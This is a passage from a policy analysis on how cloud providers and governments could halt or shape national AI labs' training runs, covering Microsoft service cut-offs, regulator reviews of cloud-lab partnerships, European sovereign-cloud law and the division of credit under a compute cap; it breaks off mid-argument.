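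If a lab split a training run between two cloud providers, someone would have to combine their billing records to see the total. The providers could share records, but they would be giving a competitor information about their customers and might break antitrust law. They could also report to a government, which would see both halves only if both companies reported to it. If one provider were American and the other French, and each reported only to its own government, the two governments would have to exchange figures. A lab with its own cluster could do half the training there, and no provider would have a record of that half.

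Heim and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this problem. They argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a lab trying to evade a cap set just above current models would need more than ten providers. They add that few companies have large enough clusters. This is a good argument about a run ten times the size of the cap, but it doesn't cover the run in the example, which exceeds the cap by two-thirds and needs only two providers.

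### What a provider can switch off

Closing an account is the easiest of these tasks because the provider controls both the machines and the software that grants access to them. The provider can also act more gradually by taking away some of the chips, slowing the work, or pausing it until the customer produces a permit. Egan and Heim consider this flexibility the great advantage of regulating cloud access instead of chip sales.

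A provider cannot easily shut down one model and leave the customer's other work running, because it would have to inspect the customer's code or data to find which machines were running that model. An order against a lab would therefore probably affect everything the lab runs on that provider's machines, including services for the lab's customers.

If a cloud provider cuts off a lab's access, it interrupts any training run in progress but doesn't necessarily destroy it. A lab that keeps backups of its progress elsewhere would lose a few hours or days of work, plus the time it took to find another cluster. If its only backups were in the same provider's storage, it could lose the whole run.

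### Documented refusals of service

The best-known recent cases of an American provider withdrawing service all involve Microsoft, and none of them involves an AI lab.

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Associated Press, 2025) cites court staff as saying that Microsoft cancelled Khan's email address and that he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Both statements can be true if Khan lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports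 that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account.

The dispute is mainly about whether Microsoft or the International Criminal Court (ICC) decided to end Khan's use of his Microsoft email. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports that Microsoft says the court itself moved his email to Proton. Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft official, told a British parliamentary committee that the ICC, not Microsoft, made the decision. Microsoft has since asked the committee to change the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so the company's firmest denial is hard to rely on. Neither side disputes that American sanctions made the account a problem. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* reports that the sanctions later spread to four of the court's judges.

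The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services a few days later because of the sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off and that Microsoft had relied on its own reading of the European rules. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month. The European Union, as well as Washington, can therefore make an American company drop a customer in a third country, because a provider with a large business in Europe has its own reasons to respect European sanctions.

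In September 2025 Smith told employees, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. No government is known to have ordered this, and Smith presented it as a company's ordinary choice about what to offer its customers. Microsoft had begun a review after *The Guardian* published allegations on 6 August that the unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians, which Microsoft's terms forbid. According to Smith, the reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not read the customer's data. Those records helped Microsoft check the allegation, but the company had learned what to look for from a newspaper.

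| Customer | Date | Basis for the cut-off | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor | Between February and May 2025 | American sanctions | Whether Microsoft or the court made the decision |
| Nayara Energy | July 2025 | European sanctions, as Microsoft read them | Whether those sanctions applied to Microsoft's service in India |
| Israeli military unit | September 2025 | Microsoft's own terms | None over who decided |

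The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 had wider effects than any of these cases, but in that case a lab, not a cloud provider, cut off the users of its own model. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies could lead to the first government-ordered refusals of large-scale computing, but the 90-day period for existing suppliers has not ended.

There is no public record of a cloud company stopping a foreign lab's training run. This is limited evidence of restraint, because cloud contracts are confidential and a lab that lost its cluster might not want investors to know. A provider can also quietly turn down a new customer or decline to renew a contract. Still, a provider would lose a great deal of money by ending a large training contract, and it has no obvious reason to do so unless a government insists. The three Microsoft cases show that a provider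 can withdraw office software and data storage from a foreign customer within days, but not how it would treat a lab that spends millions on computing each month.

### Microsoft, Mistral and "material influence"

Some critics of large technology companies think a provider can do more than stop a lab, and can use its money, computers and customers to shape what the lab develops. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered a similar question in 2024, when it had to decide whether Microsoft's partnership with Mistral counted as a merger.

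British merger law recognises several levels of control, and the lowest is "material influence". *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), published by the regulator, the CMA, explains that a company has this level of control if it can materially influence another company's policy in the market, including its strategic direction. Material influence usually comes from votes and board seats, but a supplier can also gain it if a customer becomes so dependent that the supplier can affect the customer's commercial decisions. When a lab has a contract for computing, the CMA asks whether the contract makes the lab buy from one supplier only, and whether it restricts how the lab can sell what it makes.

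The partnership had four parts, and the CMA considered each as a possible source of influence:

- Microsoft invested €15 million in bonds that would turn into shares at a later funding round. Its stake would have been under 1%, with no board seat and no special veto. Nvidia put more money into the same bond issue.
- Mistral promised to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for a number of years. This covered a "relatively modest proportion" of the computing that Mistral had under contract.
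- Mistral agreed to sell its main commercial models through Azure, but not exclusively. They were already available on Amazon's cloud and on Mistral's own platform.
- The companies might also work together on research and on models for particular industries.

The CMA concluded on 17 May 2024 that Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral AI, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership as a merger. It had formally opened the inquiry only the day before, after a two-week comment period, according to the timetable on its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) page.

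The decision also shows that Microsoft was supplying Mistral with computing in 2024, as well as selling its models. The CMA redacted what Mistral used Azure for, so it could have been training, serving or both. It also redacted the name of the company that supplied most of Mistral's computing. That company may have been CoreWeave, since Mistral's technology chief later said the lab had trained its models there.

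In *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, Hirst (2024) criticises the test of dependency as so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any investment. That may be a fair complaint from a company planning a deal, but the broad test makes the finding on Mistral more convincing, because the regulator did not find that Microsoft had enough influence to meet even a low bar.

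The finding applies only to the partnership as it was in 2024. Microsoft has since agreed to become a large tenant of Mistral's data centres, and the CMA's reasoning about financial dependency could apply to a lab that needs one tenant's payments to cover its loans. A partnership can also change while a regulator is investigating it, as Microsoft's with OpenAI did during the CMA's longer inquiry. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* suggests that some of those changes may have been a response to the inquiry.

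### What closer partnerships contain

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best evidence on how much influence a provider can obtain. The FTC used its legal powers to demand internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report uses information up to September 2024. Both labs are American and have received far more money from cloud companies than Mistral had from Microsoft, so the report is a guide to what a provider can ask for, but not to what a typical national lab has accepted.

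In these partnerships, the provider invests in the lab, and the lab promises to spend a large part of the investment on the provider's cloud.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported commitment to spend on the provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

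If these press figures are right, Anthropic promised to pay Google more than Google had invested in it. Providers also risk less than the size of their investments suggests. One provider wrote in an internal document that if its partner failed, it could rent the computers to someone else or use them itself. The labs received discounts in return, some much larger than those the providers advertise. These discounts give a lab a reason to stay even when its contract lets it leave.

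A cloud provider has much more power to stop a lab's training when the lab has agreed to use no other provider. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider and confirmed this in 2023. A lab with such a contract cannot legally move its work to another provider while the contract lasts, so a refusal of service, or even a delay in supplying chips, would harm it far more than it would harm a lab with three suppliers.

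The FTC staff also found that at least one partnership barred the lab from offering a new model through its own service before it was available on the provider's cloud. At least one partnership gave the provider advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the provider's executives advise the lab. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024.

Cloud providers influenced development most clearly through chips. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and Anthropic has said it works closely with Amazon on future versions. At least one provider saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. Using a provider's chips affects the lab's engineering but doesn't determine what the model will be able to do. It also makes a later move harder, because software written for one company's chips needs work before it runs well on another's.

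A provider can learn a lot about a lab from such a partnership, even if it never gives the lab an order. Some providers received details of how the lab trained its models, and some could see sales figures. At least one arrangement placed employees of one company inside the other. A provider with engineers in the lab could know the purpose of a training run, which an ordinary cloud company can't learn from its billing records. But the provider would be a poor inspector because it owns part of the lab and gains from its progress. Heim and colleagues warn that the two might therefore collude on false reports to the government.

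Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in its press release that such partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of important resources. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the staff report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The staff describe switching costs and access to computing as areas to watch and do not claim to have proved harm.

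### Terms of use

In theory, a provider's terms of use can also affect what a lab develops. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add AI safety rules to their contracts and enforce them without waiting for a government to act. For example, a provider could forbid customers from training models for cyberattacks.

But the provider would seldom know when a customer had broken a rule about purpose. It could learn from a journalist, as Microsoft did in the Israeli case, from a former employee of the lab, or by testing the model after its release. By then the training would be over. The rule would mostly affect labs cautious enough to obey it without being checked, although even a small risk of losing a cluster might make other labs hesitate.

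### Rival providers and open weights

The usual reply to worries about commercial influence is that a lab can switch providers. Mistral's position in 2024 supports this. It bought most of its computing from companies other than Microsoft and sold its models through several channels. If Microsoft had demanded that Mistral change a model, Mistral could have refused and lost only a modest part of its computing and one sales channel.

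Publishing a model's weights further reduces a provider's influence over sales, because customers no longer depend on any cloud's catalogue to get the model. But the lab earns less from a model that others can run without paying for it, and it still needs a cluster to train the next one.

Competition limits companies much more than it limits governments. A French lab facing unwelcome demands from Microsoft can turn to Amazon, Google or CoreWeave, but all four must obey a US sanctions order on the same day. Having four American suppliers therefore gives the lab hardly any protection against the US government, and the number of suppliers is a misleading measure of its independence unless one also counts how many countries they come from.

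The American government does not automatically share the influence that a company gains by owning shares in a lab or buying its products. Microsoft, for example, can use its position as Mistral's customer to bargain over prices or release dates. The government would have to persuade Microsoft to bargain on its behalf, and Microsoft would risk a profitable relationship by doing so.

### Which power the evidence supports

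The evidence is strongest for a provider's power to stop a training run. The provider knows which machines a lab is renting and can disconnect them, and Microsoft has withdrawn other services from foreign customers at short notice. It is untested whether a provider would do this to a large AI customer, or how quickly the lab could resume training.

A provider could also enforce limits on how many chips a lab uses or how much computing it does on the provider's machines, but it normally sees too little to enforce rules about training data or a model's purpose. Enforcing a limit on the lab's total computing would require records from every provider and from the lab's own data centres. The conditions in the FTC's study are commercial, such as rules on where a lab must release its models, and they depended on investments of billions of dollars.

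There is little evidence that a cloud provider can choose what a national lab builds. Neither regulator reported a case in which a provider decided which languages a model would support or which requests it would refuse. In 2024, shareholders other than Microsoft already held an absolute majority of the votes at Mistral, though the CMA withheld their names. Microsoft could have cut off some of the computers Mistral used, but it would have needed those shareholders' agreement to change the company's plans.

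## Whether a lab can move to other computers

When a cloud provider refuses to serve a national lab, for example because of an American order, the harm depends on what other computers the lab can use. A lab with a second cluster may lose a few days, while one that rents everything from a single company and has no chips reserved elsewhere could lose most of a year, which could ruin its next model.

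### What a lab can take with it

A lab's most valuable property consists of files, which are easy to copy. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, or about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. To resume an unfinished run, the lab also needs the records that its training software keeps for each parameter, which might bring the total to 14 terabytes. A 10-gigabit line could carry that in about three hours:

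14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 11,200 seconds

Code takes up almost no space. Training data can be larger, and a petabyte of images and video would take about nine days to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Regular backups with another company are probably the cheapest protection a lab can buy.

Other things are harder to move:

- The reserved chips belong to the provider, and a competitor whose clusters are full owes the lab nothing.
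- A half-finished run can restart elsewhere, but a cluster of a different size has to divide the model differently, and engineers need time to check that the run behaves as before.
- Software tuned for one Nvidia cluster will run on another with modest changes. Moving it to Google's or Amazon's own chips takes much more work.
- Customers who buy a model through Azure have their contracts and budgets with Microsoft. Some would follow the lab, while others would pick another model from the catalogue.
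- The provider's engineers know how to keep thousands of chips working together. Lacroix calls CoreWeave, in its own advertisement, one of the few providers with real experience at very large scale.

From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud companies from charging customers for switching providers. This will save a lab some money, but its main problem will still be finding chips.

### The alternatives compared

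The delays in this table are rough estimates for a lab that has kept backups.

| Alternative | Available scale | Likely delay | Governments that could still interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American provider | The largest clusters for rent | Weeks if chips are free, otherwise months | United States, host state |
| European operator | Power for many chips, but few large clusters ready | Months | Operator's home state, host state; United States over new chips |
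| Japanese or South Korean operator | Some large sites, with little public detail | Months | Japan or South Korea, host state; United States over new chips |
| Public supercomputer | About 25,000 processors in the EU's largest, shared by many users | Months, for an application and a place in the queue | Host state, EU; United States over new chips |
| The lab's own cluster | Up to about 18,000 chips for Mistral | None if it is running; at least half a year if it is new | Lab's home state, host state; United States over new chips |
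| Chinese cloud | Large in China, small elsewhere | Months, plus time to adapt software | China, host state, lab's home state; United States through sanctions and export rules |

Changing American providers can solve a commercial quarrel, but it is no escape from an American sanctions order, which would bind them all.

European operators are shorter of chips than of electricity. In OVHcloud's *AI Gigafactory*, the head of the French cloud company says that it has 250 MW immediately available for AI chips, enough for 100,000 of them at the earlier estimate of 2.5 kilowatts each. But the company would still have to buy the chips, and its data centres are spread over several countries, which he acknowledges does not suit pre-training, the main phase of training. A lab cut off by an American provider could therefore use OVHcloud to serve its customers more easily than to train its next large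 model.

Some of the large European sites may already have tenants. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* mentions a 230 MW site that Nscale and Aker plan to build at Narvik in Norway. The site is called Stargate Norway after OpenAI's data-centre programme, so an American lab may get capacity there before a French one does. A European operator might also drop a customer to protect its American business, as Telekom Deutschland did with Bank Melli Iran.

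Public supercomputers are safer from American orders, but they were not built to serve one customer. Agence Europe reports that Europe's most powerful "AI factory", a public computing centre for AI, has 25,000 high-performance processors. This appears to be Jupiter in Germany, which uses Nvidia Hopper chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per processor and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A lab with a tenth of the machine would get 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what Large 4 probably took to train.

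A lab's own cluster is the best fallback if it is already running, but a lab that has been cut off can't build one in time. On Mistral's timeline, seven months passed between the first racks arriving and the service going live, even though Mistral had a building ready. Starting without a building takes far longer. A Polish industry association told Rzeczpospolita that a data centre takes 49 months on average, including 25 months waiting for permits, appeals and approvals. The association wants faster permits, so it has a reason to stress the delays, but even the other 24 months would be too long for a lab in the middle of a training run.

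Moving to a Chinese cloud would protect the lab from orders to an American operator but make it similarly dependent on Beijing. American export controls have also limited the number of advanced Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can buy. If the lab used Huawei's chips instead, it would have to adapt its software, and the US government warned in 2025 that using them might break American export rules. A French lab that used Huawei's chips could find it hard to buy Nvidia chips again.

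### The largest model Mistral could train on its own chips

If every American provider refused to serve Mistral, its loss would depend on what it could still train on the 13,800 GB300 chips it bought with its March loan.

Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That rating assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips half of the numbers and that labs seldom use in large training runs. Without it the speed is half as high:

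180 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 72 = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip

The export-control figures give a similar answer for the older B200, whose 36,000 TPP works out at 2.25 × 10¹⁵. With 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the whole cluster could perform:

13,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about five times the earlier estimate for Large 4. The new cluster is more than eleven times as fast as the one used for Large 3. But the result depends a lot on the assumptions.

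| Assumption changed | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation of 30% | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Only half of the chips free for training | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| The 4,000 older Blackwell chips added | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| A run of 180 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

The number of available chips is the hardest of these to judge. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, writes that the cluster will train models for Mistral and its customers, and will also serve users. Gide, Mistral's law firm, adds that the capacity "will notably be made available to Nvidia". It is unclear whether Nvidia will rent some of the chips or has another role. Linklaters also calls the loan "limited recourse", which normally means that the banks depend on the project's assets and income for repayment. Mistral may therefore have little freedom to take chips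 away from paying customers for three months without the banks' consent.

If Mistral did get all the chips, it could train a model well above the scale of the best 2023 models but below that of the largest 2025 models. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The 13,800 chips could match GPT-4's training computation in less than three weeks but would need almost 14 months to match Grok 4's.

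The leading American labs do not publish how much compute they used to train their 2026 models. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing by four to five times a year. If that pace continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 used more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twenty times what Mistral could do in 90 days. This is an extrapolation from uncertain estimates.

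Mistral claims that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding, although Mistral probably used a small fraction of its American rivals' compute. If it had only its own machines, Mistral could therefore keep improving its models, but it could not match the largest American training runs until it had more chips.

### Sovereign clouds run on American technology

American companies have responded to European fears by selling "sovereign" cloud services. These take several forms, which offer quite different degrees of protection.

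Amazon runs its European Sovereign Cloud itself, with European staff. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that customers' data stays in the region and that Amazon keeps the service separate from its other regions. In France, local companies operate American technology under licence. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud services, and S3NS, controlled by Thales, offers Google's. Google and Microsoft also sell disconnected systems, which run in a customer's building with no link to the supplier.

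| Type of service | Protection of data | Continuity of service | New chips and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-run, with European staff | Better than an ordinary cloud, but the American parent may still have to hand over data it controls | Uncertain, because the parent would have to obey an order to stop | From the parent |
| Run by a local company under licence | Strong if the American supplier has no access | Good in the short term; the supplier could end the licence | From the supplier |
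| Disconnected from the supplier | Strongest | Good until something breaks or a licence runs out | By hand, for as long as the supplier provides them |

European customers often buy these services to keep their data away from American investigators. A lab in the middle of a training run has a more urgent need to keep its computers running. European staff who refused an American parent's order would still have to run the cluster without the parent's help. A local operator such as Bleu is better placed because it already runs the machines, but it would be vulnerable later, when the software needed a security fix.

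These services were also designed mainly for governments and companies with sensitive records. A provider that can host a ministry's files securely may not have a data center that can train a frontier model.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed a law on cloud computing and AI on 3 June 2026. According to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), the Commission wants to increase the EU's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. It aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

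The proposal sorts cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* lists what each level requires and how much government data the Commission expects will need that level.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data in European data centres | 70% |
| 2 | No remote shutdown by a non-EU state | 20% |
| 3 | Headquarters and control in the EU, staff with European nationality | 9% |
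| 4 | Further requirements on hardware | About 1%, the remainder |

Protection against a foreign shutdown begins only at level 2. If the Commission is right about the shares, most government data would be held below that level, where the rules cover the machines' location but not who can switch them off.

The act would have little direct effect on a lab such as Mistral. Its sovereignty rules apply mainly to what public bodies buy, so a private lab could keep renting from CoreWeave. The act could help Mistral sell computing, since more public bodies might want a French provider. But Digital Magazin reports that the proposal does not restrict who may build the new data centres. American operators could run much of the extra capacity, and a European lab that rented it would be no harder for Washington to cut off.

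Before the proposal can become law, the European Parliament must settle its position and then agree on a text with the member states. Two of its members, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on the proposal on 11 November. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they want accredited auditors and common European standards, to stop providers from choosing the country where the label is easiest to get. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* gave 1 December as the date for the committees' debate.

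### AI gigafactories

The EU is also trying to add computing capacity directly, through seven public-private "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced processors each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. If the processors were as fast as GB300s, a medium site could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and a large one about 8 × 10²⁶, under the same assumptions as for Mistral. Either total would exceed the estimate for Grok 4.

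No lab can plan its next model around the planned EU sites yet. Agence Europe reports that operations should start within 18 months of signing, and that a medium site needs only 25,000 processors in its first phase. If the EU awards the contracts in early 2027 and signs them that spring, the first machines might be running in autumn 2028.

Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026, but the deadline has already been extended. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives new deadlines of 3 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* has since reported another extension for the large sites, to 30 December. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías*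 (2026) reported on 22 October that nobody had submitted a bid, but this is weak evidence of low interest because bidders usually wait until the end.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for time to arrange money and contracts. She told reporters in Lisbon that she hoped to start the projects within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). An earlier call for expressions of interest drew 77 projects, although the Commission had expected only four or five.

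Funding is the larger doubt. The announced investment is €30 billion, but Open Future counts only about €1 billion in firm EU commitments. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that 18 of the 27 member states have pledged a total of about €3 billion. Public money can cover at most 35% of the investment, so private investors would have to provide at least €19.5 billion.

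OVHcloud has stayed out of the existing French consortia, partly because it thinks a single country has too few customers to repay such an investment. It also considers putting everything in one building outdated. That view is reasonable for a company that mostly runs trained models for customers, but a lab training a very large model would prefer a single site.

It is also uncertain how much of this capacity a frontier lab would get. The EU and the participating states will buy computing time for researchers, public bodies and companies of all sizes. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as places to train frontier models, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has since said that Europe need not develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it, according to Digital Magazin. If industrial users take priority, Mistral might have to rent whatever the consortium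 has left to sell.

### Excluding foreign providers or managing the dependence

People who want to exclude American providers from sensitive European work argue that competition alone will not end those providers' dominance. According to a study for the European Parliament, cited by Digital Magazin, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the EU's cloud market and European companies hold 13%. Small providers can't afford large clusters without customers, and customers choose providers that already have large clusters. Van Lanschot says that European companies are asking for customers, not subsidies. If governments reserved some contracts for them, the companies could borrow against that income to build clusters.

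Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the Commission has not gone far enough. They say the Commission presents dependence on foreign clouds as a matter of sovereignty but regulates it as an information-security risk, with a legal threshold that most public services would not reach. They expect the proposal to preserve the status quo.

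The main objection to exclusion is its cost. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, estimates that the act could cost €115 billion over ten years, ITPro reports, compared with the Commission's upper figure of €18 billion. The think tank attributes 69% of the cost to redesigning software and rewriting code. The trade body CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study.

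The estimate also includes up to €80 billion for private companies in fields such as banking, energy and health. Companies would face those costs only if the Commission used an optional power to extend the rules beyond public purchasing. Without them the total is about €35 billion, still twice the Commission's upper figure. The researchers are probably right that the Commission underestimated the work of rewriting software, even if their full estimate is too high.

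Tanner and colleagues recommend managed interdependence instead of excluding American companies. Managed interdependence is more useful for a frontier lab. If American companies stop serving Mistral, it needs enough chips run by someone else to finish a training run, which doesn't require those companies to leave Europe.

A spare cluster costs money even when it is idle, so few labs will pay for one. European operators need enough regular business to keep large clusters running, and reserving public contracts for them is one way to provide it. The case for reserving some contracts is therefore stronger than its critics allow, provided that the contracts lead to clusters large enough for training. Requiring ministries to move their email to a French provider, for example, would not help a French lab.

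### Every option still needs American chips

None of these alternatives frees a lab from American chip designers. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. The gigafactories will also depend on imported chips. After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. The letters may speed up deliveries, but they would not override an American export ban.

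Installed chips are still much harder to withdraw than a rented service. Someone would have to enter the building to take them back, and Nvidia says its chips contain no remote "kill switch". If Nvidia stopped all support, the existing drivers and training software would keep working, though without security fixes.

Only a small share of a cluster's chips break each year. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days from faulty chips or their memory. Even if every interruption had meant a dead chip, the cluster would have lost about 8% of its chips in a year. At that rate, Mistral would finish a 90-day run with 98% of its 13,800 chips still working.

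Over the following years, a lab that could not buy Nvidia's next generation of chips would fall behind rivals that could, even if its old chips never failed.

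## Working out who gives up what under an agreement

A lab that can use other computers loses less when an American provider refuses to serve it, and its government has more to offer in negotiations over a restraint agreement. How much more depends on how much of the lab's training Washington could block without an agreement.

### Three ways to assign a training run

Negotiators could assign a training run to the lab's home state, the state hosting the machines or the provider's home state. The choice makes no difference for Mistral Large 4, because the lab, the site and (on the available evidence) the operator were all French. If a French lab rented American-run machines in Sweden, the three rules would assign the run to France, Sweden and the United States respectively.

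Assigning the run to France, the lab's home state, puts responsibility where the decision to train was made. But if a lab from a country outside the agreement trained in Sweden, no member state would be responsible for the run. A lab could also avoid this rule by moving its headquarters or training through a foreign subsidiary.

Assigning the run to Sweden, the host state, closes that gap, and inspectors can visit to check where the run takes place. But it also credits Sweden with giving up a run that no Swedish company had planned. Since most of the world's advanced AI clusters are in the United States, the United States would get the credit whenever a foreign lab cancelled a run there. A lab could also split a run evenly between Sweden and Norway, and each country would record only half of it.

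Assigning the run to the United States, the provider's home state, works even if the lab moves from CoreWeave in Sweden to Amazon in Spain. But the rule doesn't cover a lab that runs its own machines, because that lab has no outside provider. It also fails where nobody knows who the operator is. Richardson and colleagues mention another possible claimant, the country of the users whose data a data centre stores, though this matters more for serving than for training.

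Some proposals combine these rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Each member would have to prevent "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training above a limit, which could make France, Sweden and the United States all responsible for the same training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments oversee both training on their territory and training by companies headquartered there. The plan also relies on American companies to report large foreign jobs in their data centres.

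Combining the rules helps prevent a run, because if one state fails to act, another may still stop it. But if concessions were counted the same way, three states could each claim credit for the same cancelled run. An agreement should therefore make several states responsible for stopping a run but count the cancellation only once. Giving each state a total training allowance would raise the same problem, since negotiators would have to decide whose allowance the French lab was using. A cap on the size of each run avoids that decision, but states could still argue over credit, compensation and blame for a breach.

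### An invented lab under a cap

In a hypothetical case, a French lab wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on American-run computers. Its own cluster could provide 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the earlier estimate for Mistral's new chips. The proposed agreement caps each training run at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This hypothetical lab is more ambitious than the real ones. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that matter in AI but have no frontier developer, meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Based on published estimates, they put Mistral and the Canadian lab Cohere below that threshold as of July 2026. A cap of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore mainly affect the models such labs train next.

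Suppose that Washington applies the cap to its cloud companies' foreign customers before France has signed anything. What each government removes is then a matter of subtraction:

removed by Washington = planned run − largest run still possible

removed by France's signature = largest run still possible − cap

The lab can no longer do its planned run, but it can still do 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at home. Washington has removed 1 × 10²⁶, and France would give up another 0.5 × 10²⁶ by signing. The table compares this with two other situations, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

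| Situation | Largest run before France signs | Removed by Washington | Removed by France's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington caps foreign customers; the lab has its own cluster | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Washington caps foreign customers; the lab has no cluster | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Washington restrains only American labs | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the lab has no cluster, France gives up nothing by signing, because the lab already couldn't exceed the cap. If Washington restrains only American labs, the French lab can still rent enough American computing for its full training run. It might also get a lower price, since American labs would need fewer chips for training and the providers would want other customers.

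In this calculation, the lab's "own cluster" means all the computers it can use without an American operator. A large enough cluster run by a European or Chinese provider would serve the same purpose.

The result also depends on how the American regulation counts computation, which can double what France has to offer. If Washington's cap covers only the work done on American machines, the lab can do 0.5 × 10²⁶ there, copy the partly trained model to its own cluster and do another 1 × 10²⁶, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁶. Washington has then removed only 0.5 × 10²⁶, and France would remove 1 × 10²⁶ by signing.

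### Who acts first

The table's figures apply if Washington acts before France. If France signed first and enforced the cap on its lab, it would remove the whole 1.5 × 10²⁶ and leave nothing for Washington to remove. Each government could therefore correctly calculate that it deserves most of the credit by assuming that it acts first.

The Shapley value, a standard method in economics for dividing a joint result like this, averages what each party adds across every possible order of joining. If the lab has its own cluster, France adds 0.5 × 10²⁶ when it goes first and 1.5 × 10²⁶ when it goes second, for an average of 1 × 10²⁶. Washington's average is 0.5 × 10²⁶. If the lab has no cluster, each gets 0.75 × 10²⁶.

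Negotiators don't have to accept an average, however. They will care more about what happens if the talks fail. If Washington would cap foreign customers anyway, France's signature is worth only the amount in the table. If Washington would hesitate to do that to an ally, the signature is worth much more. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 90% chance that Washington would act alone:

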